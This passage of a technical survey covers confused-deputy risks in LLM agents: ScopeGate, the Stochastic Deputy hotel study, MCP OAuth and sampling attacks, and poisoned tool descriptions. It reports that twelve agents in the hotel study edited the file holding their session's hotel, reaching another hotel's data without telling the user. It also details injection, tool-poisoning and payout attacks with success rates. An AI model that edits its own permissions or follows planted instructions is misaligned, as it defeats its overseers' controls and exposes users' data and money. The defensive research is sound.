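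Stripe also runs an MCP server, but the audit did not cover its internals. Stripe set December 2026 as the month when the server would start refusing API keys without the agent tag. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* lists refunds and several money movements as requiring human confirmation. One of the server's tools performs both refunds and many routine changes, so Stripe ties the confirmation to the action and not just to the tool's name. The person confirming the action still has to notice if an account number is wrong, which software with a list of correct numbers would do more reliably.

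### How often models request unauthorized calls

The auditor also compared how often 27 models requested a call they were not authorized to make. The mean rate was 0.603 for the 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. Both groups had outliers, so price is only a rough guide to a model's behaviour. The auditor chose the cheaper models for their cost and suitability for high-volume work, and does not claim that any particular company uses them in its products.

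These figures count how often the model output an unauthorized call, whether or not the call would succeed. Whether money would move depends on the software that receives the call. A default dispatch would run it and a check on the account would block it, but the model's score would be the same in both cases.

Developers who switch from a flagship model to a cheaper one may therefore need the check more. In a replica of a WhatsApp payment service, two inexpensive models, glm-4.5-air and gpt-4o-mini, each requested the unauthorized payout in all ten trials. The planted message resembled a normal finance update that fitted the agent's task. A model that refuses a blunt demand to pay a stranger may still fail here, because such a demand would be easier to recognise.

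### ScopeGate

To fill the gap, the auditor wrote ScopeGate, a program that stands between the model and the tools. It applies ordinary code to each call, in this order:

1. It checks that the tool is within the agent's permitted scope.
2. It compares the argument values with an allowlist. The unauthorized payout fails here, because the account is not in the merchant's verified set.
3. It compares any amount of money with a ceiling. An amount that is not a valid number also fails.
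4. It requires an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and perform it only once.
5. It refuses anything that the policy has not explicitly allowed.

In the published tests, ScopeGate refused all 48 of a fixed set of unauthorized calls, which included altered values, wrong data types, variant tool names, awkward amounts and missing idempotency keys. The auditor then gave an attacking model, GLM-5.2, 40 rounds to adapt its attempts. It produced an unauthorized call in 29 rounds, and ScopeGate refused every one. Nine rounds produced malformed output, and the other two produced harmless calls, which ScopeGate allowed. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test for false denials.

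These samples are small. If each attack had a 10% chance of success, all 29 would still fail about 5% of the time. A gate that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow ten in a row about 6% of the time. Even these estimates are generous, because ScopeGate gives the same answer whenever it receives the same call under the same policy. The tests mainly show how it handles the cases that its author and one attacking model produced. The auditor accepts this and lists longer adaptive attacks, timing attacks and attempts to corrupt the policy through other agents as future work.

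ScopeGate's central check is simple, which is a better reason for confidence. It tests whether an account number is in a list, so the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the planted message was, and a programmer can verify the code by reading it. But ScopeGate doesn't stop the model from being fooled, and it protects only the tools whose calls pass through it.

### Where the policy comes from

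The operator sets ScopeGate's policy through a channel that the model cannot write to. If the model could change the policy, an attacker who can make it request a payout to a new account could first make it add that account to the allowlist. The payout would then pass, because the software would be comparing one piece of model output with another.

Some systems relax this rule. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes one, Progent, in which a language model drafts and updates the rules, ordinary software enforces them, and any expansion of privileges needs approval. The approval step matters because a model that has read untrustworthy text may write permissions that shouldn't be trusted.

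Someone also has to know beforehand which values belong on an allowlist. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice from a new supplier. The invoice was written by a stranger, and its account number isn't on the list. ScopeGate would refuse the payment whether the invoice was genuine or forged. Somebody could confirm the number with the supplier and add it, but then a person has done the difficult work of checking it. Letting the agent add it would break the rule about where policy comes from.

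*ToolFence* (2026) is more flexible, using a second language model to judge each call's tool and arguments against the authenticated user's request. The judge can also receive a label for each argument, recording whether the value came from the user, a named tool or the agent's own model. ToolFence instructs the judge to distinguish a value that the user asked the agent to look up from one that merely appeared in a tool's output, and to deny the call when uncertain. The judge could therefore allow the genuine invoice. But a forged invoice would carry the same label, since the user asked for the number on the invoice and the agent copied it faithfully. The label records where the number came from but doesn't show whether it belongs to the supplier. Because the judge is a language model, developers can measure how often it errs but can't rule out errors.

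### The Stochastic Deputy

A check on argument values can also be correct but too broad. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in a hotel-management system run by Fandaqah, which employs three of the paper's four authors. The hotels are "tenants", meaning customers whose records share one database.

Software for such systems commonly takes a hotel's identifier as an argument, checks that the user is entitled to that hotel, and returns its records. This works if the calling program's code determines which hotel it names. In an agent, the model chooses the identifier, so planted text can influence it. If $\mathcal{E}(p)$ is the set of hotels that user $p$ may access, then one successful injection can reach

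$$\text{Reachable}(p) = \bigcup_{t \in \mathcal{E}(p)} \text{Rows}(t)$$

which means every record of every hotel the user is entitled to, even if the current task concerns only one. For a manager with a large portfolio, that could be a lot of data.

Baig and colleagues call a deputy *stochastic* if it meets three conditions. It holds more authority than the current request needs and chooses which part to use. It chooses by a process with no guarantee of correctness, so the same input may lead to different choices. It also receives instructions and data through the same channel, as every language model does. They argue that such a deputy can't reliably keep track of what each authority is for, even if it holds capabilities. Testing can't rule out failure, because any number of successful trials only puts a limit on the failure rate. They conclude that a security argument should not depend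 on the model behaving well, and they assume an attacker who controls it completely.

In their design, the model can't choose the hotel because no tool has an argument that selects one. The server takes the user's entitlements from a cryptographically signed token, and software below the tools applies the restriction to every database query, including any other table the query draws on. Covering those tables matters because, in the worst relationship they found between two tables, 15.72% of rows pointed to a record that was created by a different hotel and contained a guest's name and telephone number. The server also masks contact details and similar personal data in everything it returns.

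Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials with eight model configurations to test the effect of removing the hotel argument from a tool. The user was entitled to access data for three hotels and was working on one. One version of the tool took a hotel argument and checked it against the user's entitlement. Another had no hotel argument and read the hotel from the session. A third took the argument, and the prompt told the model never to retrieve another hotel's data. In some trials, the user made an ordinary-sounding request to compare the current hotel with another.

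| Version of the tool | Trials with the comparison request | Agents seen trying | Agents that got the other hotel's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel argument, checked | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| No hotel argument | 56 | 24 | 12, all by going around the tool |
| Hotel argument, checked, with a rule in the prompt | 33 | 0 | 0 |

The 26 out of 26 result is less striking than it looks, because the server accepted any of the user's three hotels and these agents asked for one of them. The user was also entitled to the data and had requested it, so it is debatable whether anything went wrong. The result does show that the check cannot distinguish wanted comparisons from unwanted ones.

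The trials with injected instructions more closely resemble an attack. With the checked argument, 46 of 132 trials leaked data. Claude Opus 5 leaked data in none of 26 trials and three GPT-5.6 models in none of 30, compared with 18 of 36 for GPT-5.4-mini and 27 of 36 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4-mini followed all 18 instructions styled as system directives and none of the 18 hidden in a guest's record. A company that changes its model may therefore change its exposure even if its own code stays the same.

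Baig and colleagues also report no leaks in 108 trials that used the same injections with the other two versions of the tool. This is weak evidence about the tools, because all 108 trials used Claude or GPT-5.6 models, which had resisted the injections even with the plain argument. The comparison requests are better evidence for removing the argument, because at least 24 agents tried to get the other hotel's data through a tool that gave them no way to request it, and the tool never returned it.

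The test system kept the session's hotel in an ordinary file, and twelve agents got the data anyway by using their command-line access to substitute another hotel. Eleven ran Gemini and one ran GPT-5.4-mini, and none told the user. Seven edited the file they had been issued, and the researchers' first detector missed these edits because it looked only for a different file. No attacker had told the agents to do this. Their behavior is good evidence for ScopeGate's rule, because an agent that can edit its own permissions can pass any check based on them.

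In the production system, the hotel list is in the signed token, and the server rejected tokens that the researchers had altered. They did not test whether it accepts a valid one. The system also uses the weaker of two designs for restricting database access. It filters records in the application, so code that bypasses the filter can read every hotel's records. The stronger design enforces the restriction in the database itself. The weaker design was also slower, and queries took about ten seconds for users with 15 or more hotels. Baig and colleagues attribute most of the delay to a missing database index.

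The formal guarantee is narrower than the experiment suggests. It ensures only that an agent will never return records from outside $\mathcal{E}(p)$, the user's whole entitlement. All 26 disclosures by the version with the checked argument were already within that entitlement. The version without the argument did better because its session covered a single hotel. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not confine an agent to the hotel intended for a session. Their design also allows a separate tool that the agent uses to select one of the user's hotels, and planted text can again influence the selection if the model makes it. To prevent this, something other than the model has to issue a credential for one hotel at a time, and a manager who wants to compare two hotels has to request a broader credential.

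## The Model Context Protocol: reused consent and servers that call the model

The hotel system uses a signed token to establish whose records an agent may read. Establishing this is harder in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), where a request can pass through programs run by several companies. One result is a confused deputy problem that can arise without a language model or planted text. MCP also has a now-deprecated feature that lets a server use the host's model during a tool call.

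### Hosts, clients and servers

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024, and developers now download its main official libraries nearly half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers* (Park, 2026) describes the protocol's three participants. The *host* is the application the user works with, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. The *server* is a program that offers tools, data or prompt templates. The *client* runs inside the host and maintains the connection to one server, so a host connected to five servers has five clients. When the model requests a tool, the client sends the call to the server and returns the result to the host.

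The host starts some servers on the user's own machine. Others run remotely and need to establish who is calling. The first version of the protocol did not require this, and authorization is still optional. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live remote servers, of which 3,233 (41%) offered their tools to anyone who connected. Most of the open servers the study examined more closely seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one let any caller query more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system.

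### How a new client can benefit from an old consent

Many of the servers that authenticate their callers use OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program sends the user's browser to an authorization server, which asks for consent. If the user agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to the program's address with a short-lived code. The program exchanges the code for an access token, which it sends with each request. The authorization server recognises the program by a client ID.

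Now suppose that an MCP server lets agents use a calendar that another company hosts. The Model Context Protocol security guidance calls such a server a proxy. The calendar company sees a single program with one fixed client ID, whichever MCP client the request came from. The MCP clients, in turn, register with the proxy and get codes and tokens from it. The guidance describes how this arrangement can go wrong:

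1. The user connects an ordinary MCP client and consents on the calendar company's screen. The company stores a cookie in the user's browser, recording that the user has approved the proxy's ID.
2. An attacker registers a new MCP client with the proxy, giving a return address that the attacker controls. The user clicks a link from the attacker that starts an authorization for this client.
3. The proxy sends the user's browser to the calendar company with its usual ID. The company finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
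4. The proxy issues a code for the new client, and the browser delivers it to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can use the calendar through the proxy as that user.

The attack requires all four of these conditions: the proxy uses one fixed client ID with the other company, the proxy lets MCP clients register themselves, the other company remembers consent in a cookie, and the proxy does not obtain consent for each MCP client before sending the browser to the other company.

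The calendar company's record correctly shows that the user approved the proxy, but it doesn't show which client the proxy is working for. Similarly, the compiler's license didn't show whose file name the compiler was using. The proxy has access that the attacker's client lacks, and uses it for the attacker. This fits Siu and colleagues' formal definition of a confused deputy if the attacker takes the place of the user who started the task.

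The proxy's operator can't change how the calendar company uses cookies, and may have to use a fixed ID because that company might not let programs register themselves. The MCP maintainers therefore require the proxy to obtain consent separately for each client. The proxy must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before sending the browser to the calendar company. If a client isn't on the list, the proxy must show a page that identifies the client, the access it is requesting and the address that will receive the tokens. The user would then see a request from a program they had never connected.

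They could still approve it. A client that registers itself chooses its own name, so the return address is probably the more useful detail on the page. The proxy must check that this address exactly matches the one the client registered.

The proxy also generates a random value, sends it along with the browser, and stores a copy to compare when the browser returns. It must store the copy only after the user has approved the client. Otherwise an attacker could make the browser skip the consent page, and the comparison would still succeed.

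In July 2026 the maintainers deprecated self-registration in favour of metadata documents, in which a client identifies itself by the web address of a document that describes it. Self-registration will keep working until a later version removes it, and proxies that support it remain exposed. Separate consent is probably still needed with the new method, because the calendar company would see only the proxy's ID, as before.

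Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and 81 of them (68%) also acted as an OAuth client of another service, as the calendar proxy does. Every server had at least one authentication flaw, and 96.6% had a flaw in how they handled self-registration. The calendar attack needs all four conditions, so the 81 servers were not necessarily all open to it. The sample is also unrepresentative, because it includes only servers that supported self-registration and leaves out 316 whose operators restricted access too strictly for testing. Better-protected servers are therefore likely to be missing from the results.

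### Tokens meant for another service

The calendar proxy needs two kinds of token, one that authorizes an MCP client to use the proxy and one that authorizes the proxy to use the calendar. A developer could save work by having the proxy accept the calendar company's token from the MCP client and forward it unchanged. The maintainers call this *token passthrough* and forbid it. An MCP server must accept only tokens that an authorization server issued specifically for it.

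A token can name its audience, the service that should receive it. If a server ignores the audience, an attacker who steals a token from one service can use it at another. If the proxy forwards the token to the calendar company, the company may trust the request as if it came from the proxy, or assume that the proxy has already checked the token. The proxy may be unable to tell its clients apart, so it can't limit how many requests each one makes. The calendar company's logs may also show the wrong program as the source of a request, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

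The ban is consistent with the capability remedy for Hardy's compiler, in which the customer hands over the right to write to one output file for one purpose. An account token usually covers much more than that, and the authorization server issued it for a different recipient.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, the official Python library enforces the audience rule only if the developer turns on a setting. If the developer leaves the setting alone, the library prints a warning and relies on the developer's own code to do the check. Version 3.0 will turn the check on by default for servers that have declared their own address.

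Checking a token's audience doesn't stop a thief from using it at the server it was issued for. The US National Security Agency, in *Security Design Considerations for AI-Driven Automation* (2026), notes that the core MCP specification does not require tokens to expire or developers to replace them regularly. A stolen token may therefore work for a long time.

### State handles and capabilities

Tools often need to keep information between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. MCP servers used to attach this information to a session, and the client sent the session's ID with every request. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, explains that the length of a session varied between hosts. ChatGPT started a new one for every tool call, so a basket would disappear before the user could add a second item. Most desktop applications kept one session for as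 long as they ran, so every conversation would share a basket.

The version of 28 July 2026 removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to keep a shopping basket between calls now returns a *state handle*, such as the basket's ID, which the model includes as an ordinary argument in later calls. Few servers need major changes. In an automated survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, 90% had no code of their own that used the session ID, and 2.5% used it to store application data.

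Handles appear in chat logs, in instructions to other agents and in whatever text the user copies. Under the security guidance, a server therefore must not treat possession of a handle as authentication, and should link each handle to a user and take the caller's identity from the verified token. Someone who finds a basket's ID in a shared transcript then can't open the basket. Session IDs had the same weakness, although fewer people saw them. Alexander reports that the Python library's session manager checked only the session ID, so any authenticated user who obtained another user's ID could take over that user's session.

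In a capability system, holding a reference to an object gives permission to use it. MCP's rule for handles works more like an access control list. The model names the basket, the token grants the right to use it, and the server combines the two.

Separating the name from the right recreates part of the problem with Hardy's compiler. Suppose a user has a personal basket and a company basket, and planted text leads the model to pass the company basket's ID. The server accepts the call because the user owns both baskets, much as the hotel system's checked tool accepted any hotel the user was entitled to. The rule for handles prevents a stranger from using the basket, but a stranger's text can still influence which basket the model chooses.

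Treating the handle as a capability would also be risky, because the model could leak it. A basket's ID is ordinary text that the model can repeat in an email as well as in a tool call, and anyone who read the email could then access the basket. File descriptors don't carry this risk, since a program can't give another program access to a file just by printing the descriptor's number.

Servers without authentication have no token to check, so they must treat possession of the handle as permission. Alexander compares such handles to document links that work for anyone who has them, and recommends generating them from at least 128 bits of secure randomness and letting them expire. That much randomness makes a handle infeasible to guess, but a leaked handle still works until it expires, which may matter to users of the 3,233 open servers that Zhou and colleagues counted.

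### Servers that ask for the host's model

In an ordinary tool call, the host sends a request to a server. *Sampling* reverses this by letting the server request a completion from the host's model through the client. For example, a server with a tool for summarising files can read a file, request a summary from the host's model, and return it as the tool's result. The server's developer doesn't need an account with a model provider, and the host still controls which model runs.

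The Model Context Protocol specification's *Sampling* page describes these model calls as "nested" inside the server's other features. In versions before July 2026, the tool call stays open while the model answers, which makes reentrancy possible. A developer could use sampling to build the refund tool from the earlier example, which asks the model for a confirmation note before marking the order as refunded.

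Sampling also raises a question of authority, because the server writes the messages that the model receives. The server can also propose a system prompt and supply tools for the model to use while it answers. An option, now also deprecated, let the server ask for context from every server connected to the host. The client may change or ignore the system prompt and the request for context. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to review and refuse sampling requests. The National Security Agency warns more generally that MCP's reversal of the usual direction of requests creates new attack paths, which it considers mostly not well traced.

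### Unit 42's three demonstrations

Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested what a malicious server could do with sampling. They assumed that the host, client and model worked correctly, but that the server was either malicious from the start or compromised later. They did not examine how a user might come to install such a server. They built a server with a working tool for summarising code and connected it to a widely used coding assistant, which they did not name.

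In the first demonstration, the server added a hidden request to the summary prompt, and the model wrote a fictional story of about 1,000 words along with the summary. The user paid for the extra text but didn't see it, because the coding assistant condensed the tool's output before displaying it. The story appeared only in the server's log.

In the second demonstration, the server's prompt led the model to include an instruction in its answer, and the answer became part of the conversation. The instruction still affected the assistant when the user later asked for ways to improve the code, and it replied in pirate speak. This change was harmless and easy to see, but an attacker could try to change the assistant's behaviour in other ways.

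In the third, the server's prompt led the model to call a tool that wrote the answer to a file on the user's machine. The model mentioned the file in the summary, but a user could easily miss it there.

These are confused deputy attacks because the server used a model that the user was paying for and, in the third case, a tool that the user had not asked the assistant to call. Each attack used a nested model call, but none involved a half-updated record, so they don't show the reentrancy hazard.

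Some of the effects don't depend on sampling either. A malicious server can put instructions in an ordinary tool result or a tool's description, which could influence the rest of the conversation. The malicious server also supplied the tool that wrote the file. A server on the user's machine usually has the same privileges as the client, so it could have written the file without involving the model. A remote server would gain more from involving the model, because it might reach the user's files by getting the model to call another server's tool. Unit 42 mentions that another server could supply the tool but does not demonstrate this. The hidden story depends most directly on sampling, because the server consumed the user's quota with a request the user never saw.

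The test covered one product, and Unit 42 warns that other hosts may behave differently. Some might show the model's full answer or warn about hidden content, which would have exposed the story. Unit 42 reports no success rates. It also withheld the product's name, so other researchers can't easily repeat the test or find out whether the vendor has changed the design. The demonstrations show that these attacks can work, but not how many hosts are vulnerable.

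Unit 42 recommends limiting the length and frequency of sampling requests, requiring approval before any tool runs, and keeping the server's requests away from the conversation history. A length limit suited to a code summary would have cut off most of the story. Unit 42 also suggests searching requests for suspicious phrases, but this is a weaker defense because an attacker can reword the text.

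### Why the maintainers deprecated sampling

The Model Context Protocol maintainers deprecated sampling and two other features in the specification version of 28 July 2026. In SEP-2577, the proposal that led to this change, they argue that few clients had adopted sampling, although it had existed since November 2024, and that it was complex to build. A correct version needs human approval, rules for choosing a model, security measures and support for repeated tool calls. A server that needs a model can instead call a model provider directly.

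According to the proposal, deprecation would also improve security, since sampling is the most security-sensitive of the three features because it exposes clients to prompt injection and data theft. Unit 42's findings support that assessment, but the main case for deprecation, that sampling did too little for too few people to justify the work, does not depend on them.

Park adds that sampling made it unclear who was responsible for what. If a server writes the prompt and the host runs the model, either developer might expect the other to ask for approval, control the cost and guard against planted instructions.

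Deprecated features remain in the specification for at least twelve months, so the earliest a later version could remove sampling is July 2027. Until then developers can use it, although the maintainers advise against adding it to new software.

### Ending the call and repeating it

The same release changed how a server asks for a completion from the model or an answer from the user during a tool call. Previously, the original call stayed active while the client responded, as Körbächer (2026) explains in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*.

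This was awkward for large services that run many copies of a server. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth and McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind the change, describes a call that reaches copy A, which sends the user a question and waits. The answer arrives as a separate request and may reach copy B, which has no record of the call. The copies then need shared storage, or the network has to send every message from one user to the same copy. The server might also have to wait for days if the user doesn't answer.

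In the new design, the server ends the call instead of waiting, and returns a result that lists the input it needs. The client gets the input and repeats the original call with the answers attached. The server can also include a string called `requestState`, which records its progress and which the client must return unchanged. Any copy of the server can then handle the repeated call.

Under this design, a tool that asks for a completion no longer makes a strictly nested model call, because the first tool call ends before the model starts. But the refund tool could still pay twice. It might pay the customer and then return a request for a confirmation note. The client gets the note from the model and repeats the call. If the server starts again from the beginning, it pays again. A lock that the tool released when the first call ended would not prevent this.

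The server could record the payment in `requestState`, but this text passes through the client, which might change it. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) therefore requires servers to treat the returned text as attacker-controlled. If the text affects permissions or the tool's main work, the server must protect it cryptographically and reject altered copies. The official Python library does this automatically, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*. The specification also recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request to prevent the text from being used for another account or call.

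These measures don't stop a client from sending the same valid text twice before it expires. If an action must happen only once, the server has to keep its own record of whether it has happened. For a refund, the developer has to write the code that marks the order as refunded in the server's database. In May 2026, before this version came out, the National Security Agency noted that MCP does not itself ensure that repeating an operation has no further effect.

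The client may also never repeat the call. A user can refuse the request for a note, and the client doesn't have to tell the server. If the tool has already paid, the order may stay unmarked indefinitely. The tool would avoid both problems by asking for all the input before changing anything.

For long-running work, Roth and McCaffrey's proposal instead has the server create a task, store its progress, and pause when it needs input. Asking for input does not end the original operation, which resumes when the answer arrives. A model call made during the pause therefore happens while earlier work is unfinished, so the reentrancy hazard remains.

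### Whether sampling still works

Two official statements seem to contradict each other. The release announcement says sampling will keep working for at least twelve months, but the Python library's documentation says a server's direct request for a completion now fails with an error on connections that use the new version.

Both are correct, because they concern separate changes. SEP-2577 deprecated sampling but left it usable. The new way of requesting input removed the channel that servers used to send their requests through. A server can still request a completion, but on a new connection it has to put the request inside the result that ends the call.

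| Version that the connection uses | Direct request during an open call | Request inside a result, then a repeated call |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 or earlier | Works if the client supports sampling | Not available |
| 28 July 2026 | Fails | Works if the client supports sampling, but deprecated |

The advice to developers also differs. The Python documentation gives the new kind of result as the replacement for direct requests, which keeps an existing server working but still dependent on a deprecated feature. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate, the maintainers instead recommend calling a model provider directly, which removes the need for sampling.

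On a new connection, a client can answer sampling requests with little human involvement. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, once a developer supplies a sampling function, the official Ruby library answers each request and repeats the tool call automatically. A person reviews the request only if the developer has built that step. The new message format doesn't prevent a malicious server from adding a hidden request for a story, so Unit 42's first attack might still work on a host that supports sampling and hides the full output.

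### Older connections and servers with their own models

Direct sampling requests will remain in use on older connections for some time. A client that supports both versions can use the old one with a server that hasn't been updated. Developers can also set the Python library to the older behaviour, which brings back direct requests and the open tool calls that go with them.

If a server follows the maintainers' advice and calls a model provider itself, its operator pays for the completion, so a hidden request no longer uses up the user's quota. The server's model also can't call the host's tools directly. But the host can't see the prompt, choose the model or ask the user for approval, and the server may send the user's data to a provider the user knows nothing about.

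The server's model can also read planted text and pass it on. Suppose a server summarises web pages with its own model, and one page contains instructions for agents. If the summary repeats those instructions, they reach the host's model in an ordinary tool result, and the host has no record of the model call that put them there. The server might also let its model use the server's tools, which could start a second operation before the first has finished. A limit on nested calls in the host wouldn't count these calls, because they never pass through the host. Park recommends that such servers disclose their use of a model in each tool's description. That would help users decide whether to connect a server, but the host couldn't verify the disclosure.

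## Third-party tools that interfere with other tools

A malicious tool can exploit an agent without planting any instructions. Many agents load third-party tools, and the model decides when to call each one using a description written by the tool's developer. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) shows how a developer can use such a description to collect or corrupt other tools' data.

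### A pool of tools from public hubs

LangChain and LlamaIndex have public collections of tools, many written by volunteers. Developers often import these tools in bundles. LangChain's documentation recommended this so that an agent could choose the most suitable tool and continue if one was unavailable. Li and colleagues found that the projects' guidelines for reviewing contributions were not designed with security in mind. A developer could therefore load a malicious tool along with several useful ones.

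A tool consists of a name, a description, a list of arguments and some code. The model sees everything except the code. Li and colleagues write its choice at step $i$ as

$$T_i = \text{select}(S_i, D)$$

where $S_i$ is the agent's context so far, $D$ is the set of descriptions of all the loaded tools, and $T_i$ is the tool or tools it chooses. No programmer has fixed the order of the calls, so anyone who writes a description in $D$ has some influence over it.

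### How a helper gets between two tools

Li and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent their net worth and asks whether to buy Apple shares. The agent's news tool requires a stock ticker, and a helper tool converts company names into tickers. The model could probably supply Apple's ticker itself, but models tend to call a tool instead, so the agent calls the helper first.

The agent may call other helper tools after the main tool to check the format of an input, explain an error or tidy up a result. A malicious tool can also replace a legitimate one if its description makes the model more likely to choose it.

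The helper can now collect data if its developer lists the user's net worth as an argument alongside the company name. The agent fills in both because both are in its context. The helper's code can then send them to the developer's server, and legitimate tools also contact their developers' servers.

The helper can also corrupt the result by returning another company's ticker, so that the agent fetches news and a price for the wrong company. In the example, the agent sees a price of $36 instead of Apple's $230 and advises the user to buy. In the researchers' tests, a helper similarly replaced Netflix's ticker with Nike's. A helper that runs after another tool can change that tool's output directly.

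### Why the agent is a confused deputy

In this example, the user shared their net worth to get advice. The agent had access to it and passed it to the helper because the helper's argument list named it, much as Hardy's compiler wrote to the billing file because a customer named it. The helper's developer had no right to the information and could not have taken it from the other tools, because neither framework lets tools read each other's results directly. Nobody planted text in a web page or an email, and the user read nothing hostile.

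Siu and colleagues' formal definition wouldn't cover this case, because users may share their own net worth with anyone. The case fits the wider usage, with the tool's developer as the outsider. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls such cases "cross-tool confused deputies" and notes that a malicious tool doesn't need access to files or email if it can get the shared model to call trusted tools that have that access. Protecting stored data doesn't prevent such attacks. In *ContextLeak* (2026), malicious tools obtained an agent's list of tools without opening any file or database.

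The agent passes on authority as well as data. If it also had a trading tool, it could use the user's money to buy shares in the wrong company. The trading tool would receive a valid ticker from an authorised agent, with nothing to indicate that the helper's developer had chosen the ticker.

### The Chord scanner

Li and colleagues built Chord, a program that attacks one legitimate tool at a time, to find out how many real tools are exposed. A language model writes two malicious helpers for the target, one to run before it and one after. Chord gives a fresh agent five tasks that suit the target and records whether the agent calls the helper in the intended position. If fewer than three attempts succeed, Chord revises the helper's description and tries again. Further rounds test whether the helper can collect the target's data and corrupt its input or output.

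The researchers gathered 166 tools from LangChain and 115 from LlamaIndex, and tested the 66 they could set up without paid accounts or complicated environments. Agents called a helper alongside 50 of the 66. The helpers collected data in 48 cases and corrupted results in 45. The exposed data included medical search queries, home addresses and the contents of documents.

Chord could count a target as "vulnerable" even if it had no bug of its own. It also needed only one of five attempts to succeed in either position. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, a target would have about a 65% chance of being counted as vulnerable after ten independent attempts.

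The median success rate for getting the agent to call a malicious helper tool before a vulnerable target tool was 100% in both frameworks. Corrupting results was harder, and succeeded in at least two of five rounds for about half of the affected tools. The researchers put the helpers in the pool themselves, so the figures don't measure how often malicious tools reach real agents.

Most of the tests used GPT-4o, now an old model. It called the helper before the target in 75% of attempts, compared with 58% for GPT-OSS-120B and 26% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Li and colleagues suggest that models with stronger reasoning are more vulnerable because they are better at inferring how one tool can depend on another. However, GPT-4o also wrote the helpers, which may have made the attacks more effective against it. Training models to resist planted instructions may not help much, because a ticker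 helper's description can look ordinary.

### How existing defences performed

Li and colleagues tried four defences on ten of the vulnerable tools. AirGap removes data from a call if the task does not seem to need it. A tool filter asks a model to discard unnecessary tools before work begins. Spotlighting marks tool output as data. An injection detector searches tool output for planted instructions. Each cell below gives two success rates, first for helpers that run before the target and then for those that run after it.

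| Defence | Agent calls the helper | Helper collects data | Helper corrupts the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% / 73% | 49% / 46% | 18% / 41% |
| AirGap | 66% / 74% | 55% / 44% | 11% / 47% |
| Tool filter | 67% / 57% | 51% / 61% | 13% / 43% |
| Spotlighting | 60% / 79% | 59% / 40% | 19% / 35% |
| Injection detector | 77% / 76% | 50% / 61% | 20% / 29% |

With five attempts per target in each position, differences of about ten points could easily be due to chance. No defence came close to stopping the attacks. Spotlighting and the detector are designed for instructions in tool output, not for incorrect data such as a wrong ticker. AirGap keeps data that seems relevant to the task, which is the data these helpers request. The tool filter removed many helpers but sometimes removed the honest tool too, and the researchers got past it by changing the helpers' descriptions.

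The researchers also attacked two complete agent designs. IsolateGPT runs each tool in isolation, but one model still plans the calls using every tool's description. In a taxi-fare task, it placed the malicious helper right after the legitimate fare tool in all ten runs. IsolateGPT asks the user before giving one tool's data to another, but the user has little reason to refuse if the helper looks relevant. ACE plans before it sees any descriptions, then matches each step to the most similar tool. The researchers wrote a description that resembled the planned step more closely than the legitimate tool's did, and ACE always chose their tool.

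### Descriptions that act before any call

The ticker helper does nothing until the agent calls it. *Jumping the line*, an April 2025 article by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an attack that needs no such call. When an MCP client connects to a server, it requests the list of tools and adds their descriptions to the model's input, so instructions hidden in a description reach the model immediately.

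In Trail of Bits' demonstration, one tool's description led the model to alter the commands it wrote for other tools so that they also exposed the user's home directory. The attack worked on Claude Desktop and the other clients the company tested. It gets around MCP's rule that users must consent before a tool runs, because the harm comes through a different tool that the user has a reason to approve. The user could inspect the command but may not notice the change, since people often ask for help with things they don't know well. The attack also gets around the isolation between servers, because the model carries the instruction between them.

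A description in $D$ is in the model's input at every step, whereas text planted in an email enters only when the agent reads the email. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, tested five existing defences against descriptions written to trigger actions such as sending money through another tool. The defences helped somewhat, but the attacks still often succeeded. The agents also completed most of their assigned tasks, so a user might not notice anything wrong.

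The effect of a poisoned tool can depend on the client. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four poisoned tools on each of seven clients in November 2025. It rated 16 of the 28 combinations safe, 7 partly safe and 5 unsafe. Four of the unsafe results were in Cursor and one was in Cline. Five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions before giving them to the model. Claude Desktop and Cline showed users every argument of a call, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values.

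Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their test only partly supports this, because the clients did not all use the same model. Cursor, which did worst, ran several models on its default setting, while some of the safe results came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 refusing to cooperate.

### ChainFuzzer and combinations of honest tools

Tools can be dangerous in combination even if every developer is honest. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step suits the request, but together they run a stranger's code. Their program, ChainFuzzer, searches for such chains in four stages:

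1. It scans the tools' source code for dangerous operations that a tool's inputs can influence. It covers five kinds: running shell commands, running program code, making network requests, evaluating templates and querying databases.
2. It works backwards from each dangerous tool. It links two tools if one's output fits the other's input, or if one saves data that the other can read. A language model then discards implausible chains.
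3. It writes a request that should lead the agent through the chain, compares the agent's actual calls with the intended ones, and revises the request until the agent follows the chain five times in a row.
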